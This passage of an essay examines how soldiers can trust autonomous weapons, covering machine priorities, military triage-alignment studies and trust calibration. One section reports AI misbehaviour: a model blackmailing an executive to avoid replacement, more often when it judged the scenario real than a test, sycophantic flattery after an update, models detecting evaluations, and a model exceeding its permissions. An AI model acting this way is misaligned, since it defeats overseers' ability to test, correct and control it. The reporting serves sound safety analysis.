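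The share of possible situations in which a crew has seen a weapon act can fall quickly as the weapon responds to more features of its surroundings. Suppose its behaviour depends on 10 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is dark or whether anyone is within twenty metres of the target. These features can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so a crew that had watched the weapon in 1,000 different combinations would have seen about 98% of them. If the makers then let it respond to 10 more features, so that it can cope with more kinds of situation, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and the same 1,000 are less than 0.1% of the total.

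In practice, a crew does not need to see every combination, because most of them differ in ways that do not matter. But to know which differences matter, the crew has to know something about why the weapon acts as it does. This is the best argument that knowing the weapon's record will not be enough.

The paradox is less convincing for autonomy that restrains a weapon. Suppose engineers give a Harpy a camera and software that breaks off the dive if there are flats beside the radar. The new Harpy is more adaptable, and its crew will find it harder to predict whether it will strike a particular radar. But if the camera works well, they can be more confident that it will not kill the people in the flats. They might reasonably trust it more, because they care about the harm it does, not about predicting each dive. More autonomy reduces justified trust mainly when it widens the range of things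 the weapon might destroy.

It is also doubtful that soldiers trust machines less as the machines become more autonomous. Mayer reports that people tend to be wary of strangers and warm to them gradually, but often expect a machine to work perfectly at first and lose that faith quickly when it makes errors. A crew might therefore trust an impressive new weapon far too much for a month and then refuse to use it. So the paradox more plausibly describes how much trust the crew's evidence supports than how much trust they will feel.

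An army that ignores the problem may end up with autonomous weapons that nobody uses. Danks told Increment that, in modern Western armed forces, the person who deployed an autonomous weapon is held responsible for what goes wrong. He thinks nobody in the chain of command would want a truly unpredictable weapon, so armed forces have a strong reason not to use these systems unless they trust them. That reason may be weaker for an army that is losing or that rarely punishes officers for killing civilians.

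### Can a machine betray anyone?

Some philosophers would say that Roff and Danks misuse the word "trust". Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on him. Immanuel Kant was so punctual that his neighbours could tell the time by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, since he did not take the walk for their sake. On Baier's view, people who trust someone accept that he could show them ill will, or a lack of goodwill, and expect that he won't. A drone has no will, good or ill, so on this view soldiers can rely on it but cannot trust it.

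*Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a study of military command for the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, describes several versions of this objection. Some writers hold that talk of trusting today's AI is misplaced because it has no intentions or moral agency. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson goes further and argues that people need not trust AI, because engineers can design it for accountability and people can answer for its failures.

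Trust in a machine is hard to define if it does not involve goodwill. *Keep Trusting*, which defends the idea of trustworthy AI, concedes that an account based purely on what people know or believe about a system can hardly separate trustworthy AI from merely reliable AI. In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock see a dilemma in earlier accounts, which either reserve trustworthiness for full agents, so that calling AI trustworthy makes no sense, or reduce it to reliability.

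However, Roff and Danks's argument depends less on goodwill than it seems to. A soldier has to decide whether to walk down a street in front of the weapon, and his decision is the same whether philosophers call his attitude trust or reliance. Their argument can be restated entirely in terms of reliance. Soldiers can rely on a rifle because they know its record, but they cannot rely on an adaptable weapon in new situations unless they also know what it prioritises. Balis and O'Neill similarly define trust as positive expectations of an AI's behaviour, without assuming that it has a motive. *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, which argues that people do not need morally trustworthy AI, also treats moral trustworthiness and reliability as separate dimensions.

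But comrades are trustworthy partly because they know that others depend on them, and the restatement leaves this out. That knowledge gives a soldier an extra reason to hold his position, and he will be ashamed if he runs. An officer can use this by giving a nervous corporal slightly more responsibility than his record warrants, in the hope that he will live up to it. *The Value of Trust*, the opening chapter of a book on the philosophy of trust, distinguishes trust that follows the evidence from trust that goes beyond it, and argues that trust should normally follow the evidence. Between people there are sensible exceptions, such as the officer's trust in the corporal. It is hard to think of one for a weapon, because the crew's trust does not improve its software's performance, so operators should trust it only as far as their evidence supports.

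Calling a weapon a comrade may make that harder for them. Mayer notes that people naturally attribute human traits to machines. This can improve cooperation, but it has also led to unfortunate emotional attachments to bomb-disposal robots, and humanlike speech can encourage people to trust a machine too much. A team may grieve for its robot much as it would for a dead comrade, but that grief doesn't help it predict how the next robot will behave. Baier's distinction is a useful warning here. The interpersonal trust that Roff and Danks want can include knowledge of a weapon's priorities, but not loyalty from the weapon.

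### Trusting the people behind the weapon

If a faulty drone kills a soldier, his friends may well feel betrayed, but they will blame the company that sold it or the officials who passed it as safe, rather than the drone. Perhaps the soldier had been trusting those people and not the drone, in which case Roff and Danks were wrong to look for trust between soldier and weapon.

Several writers come close to this view. Balis and O'Neill expect that in more mature uses of AI the trustee will usually be both the system and its provider. They consider organisational trust the hardest kind to establish and arguably the most critical. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes AI as a "socio-technical system" made up of the technology, the people with a stake in it and the institutions that influence them. Mayer cites research on automation in which people extend their trust in a designer to the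 machine because they believe the designer meant well. Roff herself told the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, that even the best robot will not be used as its designers intended if the organisation is culturally unprepared for it or trains its operators badly.

Purves and colleagues give the most definite account of what an institution would have to do. They argue that an AI system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly provides evidence of both. They apply this only to AI that informs decisions about whether a person qualifies for beneficial or harmful treatment. An autonomous weapon does not inform anyone's decision, so their account does not directly cover it. The account might cover software that recommends people as targets.

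If one extends the account to weapons anyway, most armed forces would not meet its demand for public evidence, because they keep their test results and failures secret. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) observes that the personnel who use these technologies, the public and allied countries all have to be able to trust them, and that allies need confidence in each other's developments. Under secrecy, an operator with the right clearance may get to read the test report, while an ally may get a summary and a family living near the front will get nothing.

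An official body could formalise trust in institutions by certifying each weapon. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an opinion piece by a robotics professor who had flown fighters for the US Navy, raises "meaningful human certification" as an alternative to the more familiar demand for meaningful human control. Certification would shift much of the burden of judging the weapon from the operator to the testers, who have more time and better instruments.

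A soldier who trusts a weapon also trusts the institutions behind it, and when the weapon is new to him, they may be the only part of that trust he knows anything about. But he can trust an institution completely and still have good reason to doubt its weapon in a particular place. The pilots whose computers shut down at the international date line had no reason to think that the engineers were careless or meant them harm. An institution can vouch only for what it knows, and a weapon that adapts to new situations will face some that its makers never tested. The makers can be held responsible for testing it honestly and telling users its limits. Danks told Increment that developers still need to work out how to tell users where a system will work and where it probably won't.

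The institution's priorities may also differ from the operator's. Danks says the technology should support "our" intentions, values and goals rather than those of the company that produces it. A manufacturer that wants to sell drones may tune them for a high hit rate. An infantry platoon living in a village would probably prefer drones that hold fire when a target is uncertain, but it cannot tell from the manufacturer's reputation how its drones are tuned.

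When a replacement joins a platoon, the other soldiers at first have to trust him on the army's word. Within a few weeks they have seen him tired, frightened and bored, and can judge him for themselves. Roff and Danks could accept that the army's word also gives soldiers a reason to trust an autonomous weapon, but reply that soldiers never come to know the weapon in this way and so must keep relying on the army's word.

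### Whether knowing why is only better prediction

Danks's reason for valuing explanations seems to undermine his distinction between predictability-based and interpersonal trust. He told Increment that explanation and transparency are valuable because people need that information to trust a system in a surprising situation. He added that it is very hard to know whether a system will do the right thing without knowing what it prioritises, how it values the world and what actions are available to it. On this account, people want to know why a system acts so that they can predict what it will do, which would make interpersonal trust a form of predictability-based trust with better evidence.

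This seems correct as a point about purpose. Someone who knows that a car's navigation system minimises travel time can use that priority to predict that it will choose the next fastest road when a bridge closes, even if he has never seen it do so. He can guess in the same way that it might send him down a flooded farm track if nobody programmed it to take account of water.

However, the difference in evidence is large enough to matter. Suppose that two drones have each gone through 200 exercises with a person standing near the target, and that each held its fire every time. Drone A's software detects people. Drone B's software detects the colour orange, because everyone at the range wore an orange safety vest. An operator who has one of these drones, and knows only its record, cannot tell which it is. More exercises on the same range won't help him, because by Bayes' rule

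odds of A to B after the exercises = odds before × (chance of the record if A) / (chance of the record if B).

Both drones would hold fire in every exercise, so the chance of that result is 1 for either drone. If he began with even odds, he still has even odds after 2,000 exercises. In a village where nobody wears orange, drone A would hold its fire and drone B might not.

A single exercise without the vests could have revealed the difference. This supports the objection, because it means people can learn why a system acts by watching it, provided they vary the conditions in the right way. But the operator will only think of removing the vests if he has asked himself why the drone held its fire. Roff and Danks need only the distinction that predictability-based trust relies on a record, while interpersonal trust relies on an explanation that lets people judge which differences between the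 range and the village matter. The two kinds of trust need not be separate attitudes, and a crew can move gradually from one towards the other.

A soldier who can explain how a trustee behaves will trust it only if she also finds its priorities acceptable. She may understand an enemy sniper's aims and habits well enough to predict him for weeks, but she would not trust him. Roff and Danks allow for this when they describe the behaviour that earns interpersonal trust as "interpretable and sensible", and Danks's later work gives a critical role to the values of the person doing the trusting. Two people can therefore understand a weapon equally well and disagree about whether to trust it. Suppose it accepts a small risk to friendly troops to destroy more enemy vehicles. The headquarters that planned the attack may think this sensible, while the platoon nearest the vehicles may not.

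Even a good explanation leaves some uncertainty. Soldiers who know each other well are still sometimes wrong about who will panic. McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that trusting AI means accepting some uncertainty about what it will do, whereas legal debate is usually about how people can keep appropriate control of it. The Red Cross thinks the law requires a commander to be satisfied in advance about every strike a weapon might make. An operator might have well-founded interpersonal trust in a drone even though his commander could not meet that requirement.

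Few targeting systems are likely to be as easy to explain as drone A in the example, which holds fire near people. The comparison with a comrade works only if a real weapon's priorities stay much the same from the training range to the battlefield and its operators can find out what those priorities are.

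## Whether a weapon can have values and dispositions that operators can learn

A traditional chess program assigns each piece a value, typically 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight and 9 for a queen, and uses these values to decide which exchanges to make. Someone who plays against it for a few evenings learns that it will give up a knight to win a queen, and can predict this in positions they have never seen. The program has priorities that a person can learn, even though it has no feelings about the pieces.

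A machine can have values, beliefs and dispositions in a modest sense. Its values are whatever it gives priority to when two aims conflict. Its beliefs are its estimates of the world, such as how likely it is that a shape is a lorry, and it has dispositions in the same sense as a soldier does. None of this requires consciousness. Roff and Danks hope that operators could get to know a weapon somewhat as they know a comrade, which requires only that the weapon have values, beliefs and dispositions in this sense. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar way of talking, which he called the intentional stance, in which people may treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires whenever doing so helps them predict it.

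Describing a weapon as having values is useful only when it weighs one thing against another, because someone who knows how it weighs them can predict what it will do in cases they have not seen. This applies to a drone that chooses between targets, or between attacking now and waiting. Saying that a landmine believes there is a tank on top of it and wants to destroy the tank adds nothing to what the engineer already knows, which is that the mine explodes under enough weight.

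An operator who wants to know whether a drone will fire into a market needs to know what number the programmer typed in and whether it will stay the same. Others will object that this number is not a real value, because real values involve understanding why something matters. That is a good reason not to blame or praise the drone, but it doesn't change what the operator needs to know.

### Two drones and a crowd

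Suppose that two drones recognise military vehicles equally well, and estimate equally well how many civilians an attack would hit. Each drone's software awards 100 points for destroying the vehicle and subtracts a penalty for every civilian it expects to hit. The drone attacks if the total is above zero:

score = 100 − (penalty × expected number of civilians hit)

Two drones are following a military vehicle that drives from an open road into a town. One has a penalty of 50 points per civilian and the other 1,000.

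| Where the vehicle is | Expected civilians hit | Score at penalty 50 | Score at penalty 1,000 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0.01 | 99.5 | 90 | Both attack |
| Edge of town | 0.05 | 97.5 | 50 | Both attack |
| Market street | 0.5 | 75 | −400 | Only the low-penalty drone attacks |
| Dense crowd | 3 | −50 | −2,900 | Neither attacks |

An operator who watches these drones can estimate their penalties. If a drone attacks when it expects to hit *h* civilians, its penalty is less than 100/*h*, and if it holds fire, its penalty is at least 100/*h*. The low-penalty drone attacks in the market street and holds fire over the dense crowd, so its penalty is between about 33 and 200. The other drone attacks at the edge of town and holds fire in the market street, so its penalty is between 200 and 2,000. Exercises with crowds of intermediate size would narrow both ranges.

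An operator cannot tell these two drones apart by repeating exercises in which they act alike, such as those on an open road or over a dense crowd. The same was true of the drones that held fire near people in orange vests. An army that trains only on an empty range for safety could fly either drone for a year without learning which one it had.

Even a well-chosen exercise can mislead operators, because a drone's behaviour depends on its beliefs as well as its values. Suppose that the high-penalty drone's camera fails to detect nine out of ten people under the awnings in the market street. The software's estimate of civilians hit then falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the score comes out at 50, and the drone attacks. To observers on the ground, it behaves like the low-penalty drone. Observers face the same problem with a soldier who fires into a crowd, since he may not have seen the people or may not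 have cared.

The operator could find out which explanation is right by moving the dummies out from under the awnings and running the exercise again. The drone with the poor camera would now hold fire, while the low-penalty drone would still attack. If the software displayed its estimate of the number of civilians, he might not need the second exercise. An engineer can fix the first drone with a better camera and the second by raising the penalty. Until then, the first is dangerous where civilians are hard to see, while the second is dangerous even where they are in plain view.

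Real weapons are unlikely to be this simple. Software that has learned from examples may contain no single number for the penalty. Its priorities may be spread over millions of parameters and change with the light or with what people are wearing. The operator would then have to estimate a pattern with exceptions. A fixed penalty is also a crude substitute for the rule of proportionality, because the military advantage of destroying a vehicle depends on the commander's plans that day, and the drone probably has no information about them.

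### Attempts to measure such priorities

The most serious attempt to measure such priorities and relate them to trust is In the Moment, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched in 2022. One aim was to develop a score for how closely an algorithm's decisions match a person's that would predict whether that person will trust the algorithm (DARPA 2022). The programme started with battlefield triage, where good medics often disagree about whom to treat first.

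In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues first give a medic difficult scenarios to find out what he prioritises. They describe four attributes. "Merit focus" is how far he favours patients who were not to blame for what happened, and "affiliation focus" is how far he favours patients from his own unit. The other two are how much weight he gives to his own safety, and whether he tends to look for more casualties or stay with the ones he has.

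Engineers then set an AI to the same levels. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by one of the companies that build these systems, describes the method. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, and the system then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to the target. Suppose the target for affiliation focus is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model rates "treat our own sergeant first" at 0.9 and "treat the stranger first" at 0.2, the system chooses the sergeant. These targets are the system's values in the modest sense, and changing this one to 0.1 makes the system choose the stranger.

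*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes an earlier set of triage questions built on the same idea. Each answer expresses a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion, and the AI has to pick the one that matches the level the researchers chose. The questions have no medically correct answer.

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Participants answered the scenarios, then saw the decisions of three AIs and rated their trust in each. One AI was set close to the participant's own attributes, one was set far from them, and a baseline AI had no such setting. Participants trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own, with a correlation of 0.22 when the researchers varied one attribute and 0.23 when they varied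 several. Those correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but a correlation of 0.22 means that the match accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

The effect on delegation looks much larger. When participants had to choose between the matched AI and the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. According to Kitware, the programme's target for its second phase was also 85%, up from 60%. A later Kitware article, *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), describes the goal as raising the proportion of decisions that people delegate to AI. That is a much stronger claim, because a medic who has to choose between two AIs may prefer one without wanting to delegate decisions to either.

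Some features of the programme make its results more credible. DARPA (2023) gave the evaluation to CACI, which is not one of the contractors building the AI. Manufacturing Business Technology's *DARPA Taps RTX to Attune AI Decisions to Human Values* reports that, in the planned tests of trust, experts would see a record of decisions without knowing whether a person or an AI had made them. Hiding the source keeps a general dislike of machines from affecting the ratings, but it also leaves out much of what matters to a soldier standing beside a weapon, who knows that it is a machine.

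A pilot study from the same programme found a similar pattern among civilians. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, showed triage dilemmas to 263 people with no medical training, most of them recruited through Reddit. Each person made a choice, then saw a supposed decision-maker face a similar dilemma and choose either the same way or the opposite way. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the choices matched. The study's statistics do not support the abstract's claim that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the AI, since the terms that would show such an effect have p-values of 0.89 and 0.36.

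The four-page paper *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (Summerville, Marti and colleagues, 2025), listed by Wright State University, almost certainly belongs to the same programme. Summerville and colleagues presented it at a workshop that, according to IEEE CAI's *Human Alignment in AI Decision-Making Systems* (2025), was held in support of In the Moment. Amy Summerville and her co-author Alice Leung are also among McVay's co-researchers.

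One US Air Force project has dealt directly with weapons. A proposal on Inknowvation describes an AI-based system for calibrating operators' trust in the ethical behaviour of lethal robots, so that people trust a robot's conduct as much as it deserves. The company behind the proposal had already worked on trust in machines' technical abilities. The proposal gives only the company's plans, which were to review the literature, find an Air Force customer, build and demonstrate a prototype, and then adapt it for use in the services. Ewart de Visser, named in the proposal as a consultant, later helped to run the evaluation of In the Moment.

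Triage is very different from using weapons. A medic in these studies chooses among patients he is trying to save, and the programme deliberately picked problems with no single right answer, whereas attacking a target can be plainly wrong. The studies show that engineers can adjust an AI's priorities and that people respond to the difference, which is roughly what the modest account of machine values requires. But the researchers measured and matched the priorities themselves, so the studies do not test whether an operator can work out a weapon's priorities by watching it.

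### Whether dispositions persist in combat

Operators benefit from learning a weapon's dispositions in training only if the weapon still has them in combat. Even people's dispositions are less stable than they may seem. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus to give a talk, and placed a man slumped in a doorway on their route. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry. Someone who had observed the students only when they had time to spare would have overestimated how often they would help when hurried.

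McVay and colleagues found that the attributes they measured in people using the scenarios also predicted how those people behaved in a more realistic virtual reality triage exercise, including whom they treated first and how they responded to a threat. But a machine's dispositions can fail to carry over in ways that have no close equivalent in a soldier.

A machine may learn a different goal from the one its trainers had in mind. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program still ran skilfully to the right-hand end, often straight past the coin. It had learned to go right, and nobody could have seen this while the coin was in its usual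 place.

This is worse than an ordinary breakdown because the program kept all its skill. A drone that has never learned to fly in snow will probably crash in it, whereas one that has learned the wrong goal will fly well and hit what it aims at, which may be the wrong target. A penalty that an engineer has written into the software does not have this problem in the same form, although the estimates used in the calculation may still be learned.

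Updates can also change a machine's behaviour after people have got used to it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests and user trials had looked good, and that it had released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. This gives Roff and Danks some support, since people who had spent time with the model noticed a problem that the tests had not shown. But it also shows how quickly an update can make people's familiarity with a system out of date.

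A weapon in a long war would need frequent updates, because the enemy keeps changing its vehicles, camouflage and jamming. An update that improves recognition of a new kind of lorry might also alter how the drone behaves near crowds. Soldiers change too, sometimes for the worse after months at the front, but their comrades can see it happen. A software update can change how every drone in a brigade behaves overnight without changing how the drones look.

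A further difficulty is that general-purpose AI models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 conversations and prompts. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

This matters because a model may behave differently in the two cases. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put Claude Opus 4 in an invented company where it could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so the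 runs may have differed in other ways too. Still, someone who had seen only the runs that the model said were tests would have greatly underestimated how often it resorted to blackmail when it said the situation was real.

In a more recent case, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do. The tests revealed the problem before the model reached the public, but one of the best-funded developers in the world evidently could not get its own model to stay reliably within its authorised scope. Soldiers would badly need the same disposition in a weapon with orders to stay inside a certain area and attack only certain targets.

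None of this evidence concerns fielded weapons. All of it except the video game concerns general AI models, which write, program and use other software. The code that recognises a vehicle in a drone's camera image cannot recognise that it is being tested, and a separate, much simpler program can keep the drone inside its area. Such a weapon may be more stable than a chatbot because it can do much less. It could still respond to some feature of the training range that is missing at the front, as happened in the video game with the coin. The results about tests would become directly relevant if armed forces used general models to plan attacks. Anthropic has argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

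It is therefore reasonable to assume that a weapon's dispositions will persist if its software stays the same and the battlefield resembles its training range in the ways that affect its behaviour. The operator may not know whether the battlefield is similar enough. Danks told Increment that a person should be able to look at the system and its surroundings before each mission and decide whether it should start. He is wary of an ordinary off button because the enemy would try to use it.

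An army can also limit the damage from misjudging a weapon. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) analyses how a person should delegate risky decisions to an AI that may not share their aims. In its model, which concerns matters such as medical treatment, the person can cap how often the AI intervenes and restrict the information it receives. The paper finds that the best restriction is uneven, so that the AI learns more about one kind of outcome than another. A rough military equivalent would be to let a drone use what it sees to call off an attack, but never to choose a new target. The crew would then depend less on having judged the drone's priorities correctly.

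### Whether a match is a reason for trust

If a weapon's dispositions persist and its priorities match the operator's, he has good reason to expect fewer unpleasant surprises, because the weapon will usually do what he would have done. But he has reason to trust it only if what he would have done is right.

People tend to trust those who agree with them. Ethical Psychology (2025) relays the results of five studies in which 1,234 participants judged how far to trust people who had faced moral dilemmas. Participants consistently placed more trust in people who had decided as they would have. Whether those people had followed strict moral rules or tried to do the most good overall made no consistent difference. The civilians in Smith and colleagues' study responded the same way to a decision-maker that agreed with them, though they knew almost nothing else about it.

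In triage, this may be harmless when two patients need help equally badly, but it may not be when their needs differ. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which medics treat wounded soldiers, whichever side they fought on. A medic with a high affiliation focus might still want to treat his own comrades first. An AI set to match him would also rank them first, and he would probably trust it more because it matched a preference that the law forbids him to act on.

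The same could happen with the two drones. An operator who has lost friends to an enemy hiding among civilians may come to think that a penalty of 50 is about right. He will find the low-penalty drone sensible and be infuriated by the high-penalty one, which keeps letting the enemy escape into the market. If the army then adjusted the drones to suit their operators, it would remove a disagreement that might have made him reconsider.

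Matching also requires a decision about whose priorities the weapon should have, since the operator, his commander and the platoon on the next street may all want different things. If engineers matched each drone to its own operator, two identical drones in one company would behave differently over the same crowd, and each would be harder to predict for everyone except its own operator. The commander, who answers for the attacks, would have to know every operator's priorities as well as the weapon's. It would be more sensible to give the weapon the priorities that the law and the commander's orders require, and to train operators to understand those priorities even where they disagree with them.

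How closely a machine's values must match a person's depends on how much the person delegates to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that delegating every kind of problem to a machine with different values is rational only if the match is nearly perfect. In a particular context, delegation can be rational despite a poor match. The two drones' penalties differ by a factor of twenty, but they do the same thing on the open road, so a commander who thinks 1,000 is the right penalty could send either one there if he were sure that the vehicle would not reach the town first.

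By the same analysis, a capable machine with worse values can also be a better choice, under some conditions, than a well-matched one with a shorter reach. An army might accept this trade-off for a long-range drone, but civilians near its targets would suffer much of the harm.

Holbrook and Wagner (2025), in *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust*, argue that people trust AI too much to begin with, and that a system that served their interests would often have to estimate this tendency and counteract it. A weapon's display might do this by showing the operator who approves a strike an estimate of how many civilians it would hit, or how little the street below resembles the places where the weapon's makers tested it.

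The studies of matching so far do not show whether it produces well-founded trust. McVay and de Visser (2025) write in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems* that researchers need to find out whether aligned systems are better as well as whether users trust them more. Higher ratings and a preference for the matched AI are evidence only about trust. A more informative experiment would give operators one weapon that shares their priorities but makes clear mistakes, and another that has different, lawful priorities and performs well. If operators still preferred the first after seeing both at work, the match would be making them trust the wrong weapon.

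## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

An operator's trust in a weapon is calibrated when it matches the weapon's trustworthiness and changes with it. The idea comes from research on autopilots, factory controls and other automation that operators could usually override or switch off. To tell whether trust is calibrated, researchers have to measure how much the operator trusts the system and how much he should, and they have trouble measuring either.

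### Calibration, resolution and specificity

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They define calibration as how closely a person's trust in a machine matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and undertrust is trust that falls short of them.

Trust can be right on average and still be of little use. Suppose three models of drone identify 50%, 70% and 90% of their targets correctly, and a soldier expects 68%, 70% and 72%. His average is right, but he trusts the best drone barely more than the worst. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

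Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of a machine or a particular situation. A crew's trust has functional specificity if they trust a drone's autopilot but not its target recognition. Trust has temporal specificity if it changes with the machine's capability from one moment or situation to the next. Suppose a drone identifies 95% of targets correctly in clear weather and 65% in snow, and it snows on half the days. An operator who expects 80% every day is right on average but overtrusts the drone by 15 percentage points in snow and undertrusts it by 15 in clear weather.

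Trust can also match a system's performance by accident. Suppose a salesman makes up a performance figure of 80% for a drone, and it happens to be true. The customer's trust then matches the drone's performance, but if a software update changes that performance, he has no reason to revise his trust. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, cite a stricter standard, under which trust is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness caused it.

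Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust in automation: what it does, how it works, and why its designers built it. A record of what a weapon does is enough for predictability-based trust. The other two kinds come closer to what Roff and Danks want operators to learn, although a designer's purpose is not the same as a weapon's priorities. Lee and See report that trust based on only one kind of information can be volatile.

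In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is overreliance on it, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

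Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which are common when designers ignore the base rate. On the road where 10 vehicles in 1,000 were military, about two thirds of the vehicles the software flagged were civilian. If the software only alerted an operator, he might soon ignore the correct alerts too. Parasuraman and Riley also describe automation "abuse", in which designers and managers automate tasks without properly considering how people will perform afterwards, leaving the operator whatever tasks remain. If an army gives one soldier the stop buttons for twenty drones and then blames him for overtrust, it has probably made this mistake.

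Razin and Alexander (2024) warn in *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for military testers, that maximising trust would produce overtrust. They add that vendors generally have an interest in maximising it, so testers need to assess both trust and trustworthiness for themselves. Armies, however, often talk about trust as something to increase. The Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, for example, lists ensuring soldiers' trust as one of its tenets, according to Mezzacappa (2025).

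### One hundred nominations

Suppose targeting software nominates 100 objects for attack and is right about 80 of them. An operator has to approve each strike, so the software is not an autonomous weapon, but the example shows what a measure of trust can miss.

Operator A knows the software is right 80% of the time, so he accepts a random 80% of its nominations. Operator B studies each image and accepts 72 of the correct nominations and 4 of the errors.

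| | Operator A (on average) | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations accepted | 80 | 76 |
| Correct nominations accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Errors accepted | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Errors as a share of those accepted | 20% | 5% |

Operator A's acceptance rate matches the software's reliability exactly, and a study that recorded only acceptance rates would judge him slightly better calibrated than B. Yet he passes four times as many errors. A simple measure of the difference is

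discrimination = share of correct nominations accepted − share of errors accepted

For A this is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and for B it is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A's checking adds nothing, because the nominations he accepts contain the same proportion of errors as the ones he was given.

An operator who cannot tell good nominations from bad should accept all of them or none, rather than accept 80% to match the system's 80% reliability. As far as the operator can tell, each nomination has the same 80% chance of being right, so any reason to accept one is a reason to accept them all. Which choice is better depends on how much worse it is to strike the wrong object than to miss a target.

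*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes a similar distinction between trust, which is a broad impression of a system, and reliance, which people decide case by case. It gives the example of a person who highly trusts a system that aligns with him without properly assessing its advice. The medics who preferred an AI with priorities like their own could have been making this mistake.

### Asking people how much they trust a system

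Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. The most widely used comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), which the US Air Force published. People rate twelve statements. Seven express trust, such as confidence in the system, and five express distrust, such as a belief that it is deceptive.

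The scale is popular more because of habit than quality. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on robots, point out in its entry *Trust in Automation* (2025) that the scale's developers tested single words and then turned them into statements without reporting how. It is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the scale skews towards positive ratings, so a tester who used it might overestimate a crew's trust.

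Researchers also disagree about how to score the answers. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the five distrust answers and average all twelve. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested this assumption in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024) with 1,485 people, who watched and rated trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. The answers fitted a single scale poorly but two separate scales acceptably. The Army Research Laboratory (2024) has also re-analysed older data with separate scores for trust and distrust.

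The difference could matter for a weapon. Suppose an operator gives every trust statement 6 out of 7 because the drone has worked each time, and every distrust statement 6 because nobody will tell him how it was tested. Reversing the distrust answers turns each 6 into a 2, so his average is about 4.3. A colleague who has never seen the drone and marks 4 throughout averages 4. Their combined scores are almost the same, although the operator has a strong and perhaps justified worry that his commander should hear about.

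Wojton, Porter and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, designed a newer questionnaire, the Trust in Automated Systems Test (TOAST), and checked it on military-affiliated and civilian samples. Four of its nine statements concern how well people understand the system, and five concern its performance. This makes it better suited to measuring calibrated trust than a general question about confidence, because operators who don't know a weapon's limits cannot adjust their trust to them. But TOAST relies on people's own reports of whether they understand the limits, so someone who is confidently wrong about where a drone fails would score high.

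People who score high on trust are not always careless. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

### Watching what people do

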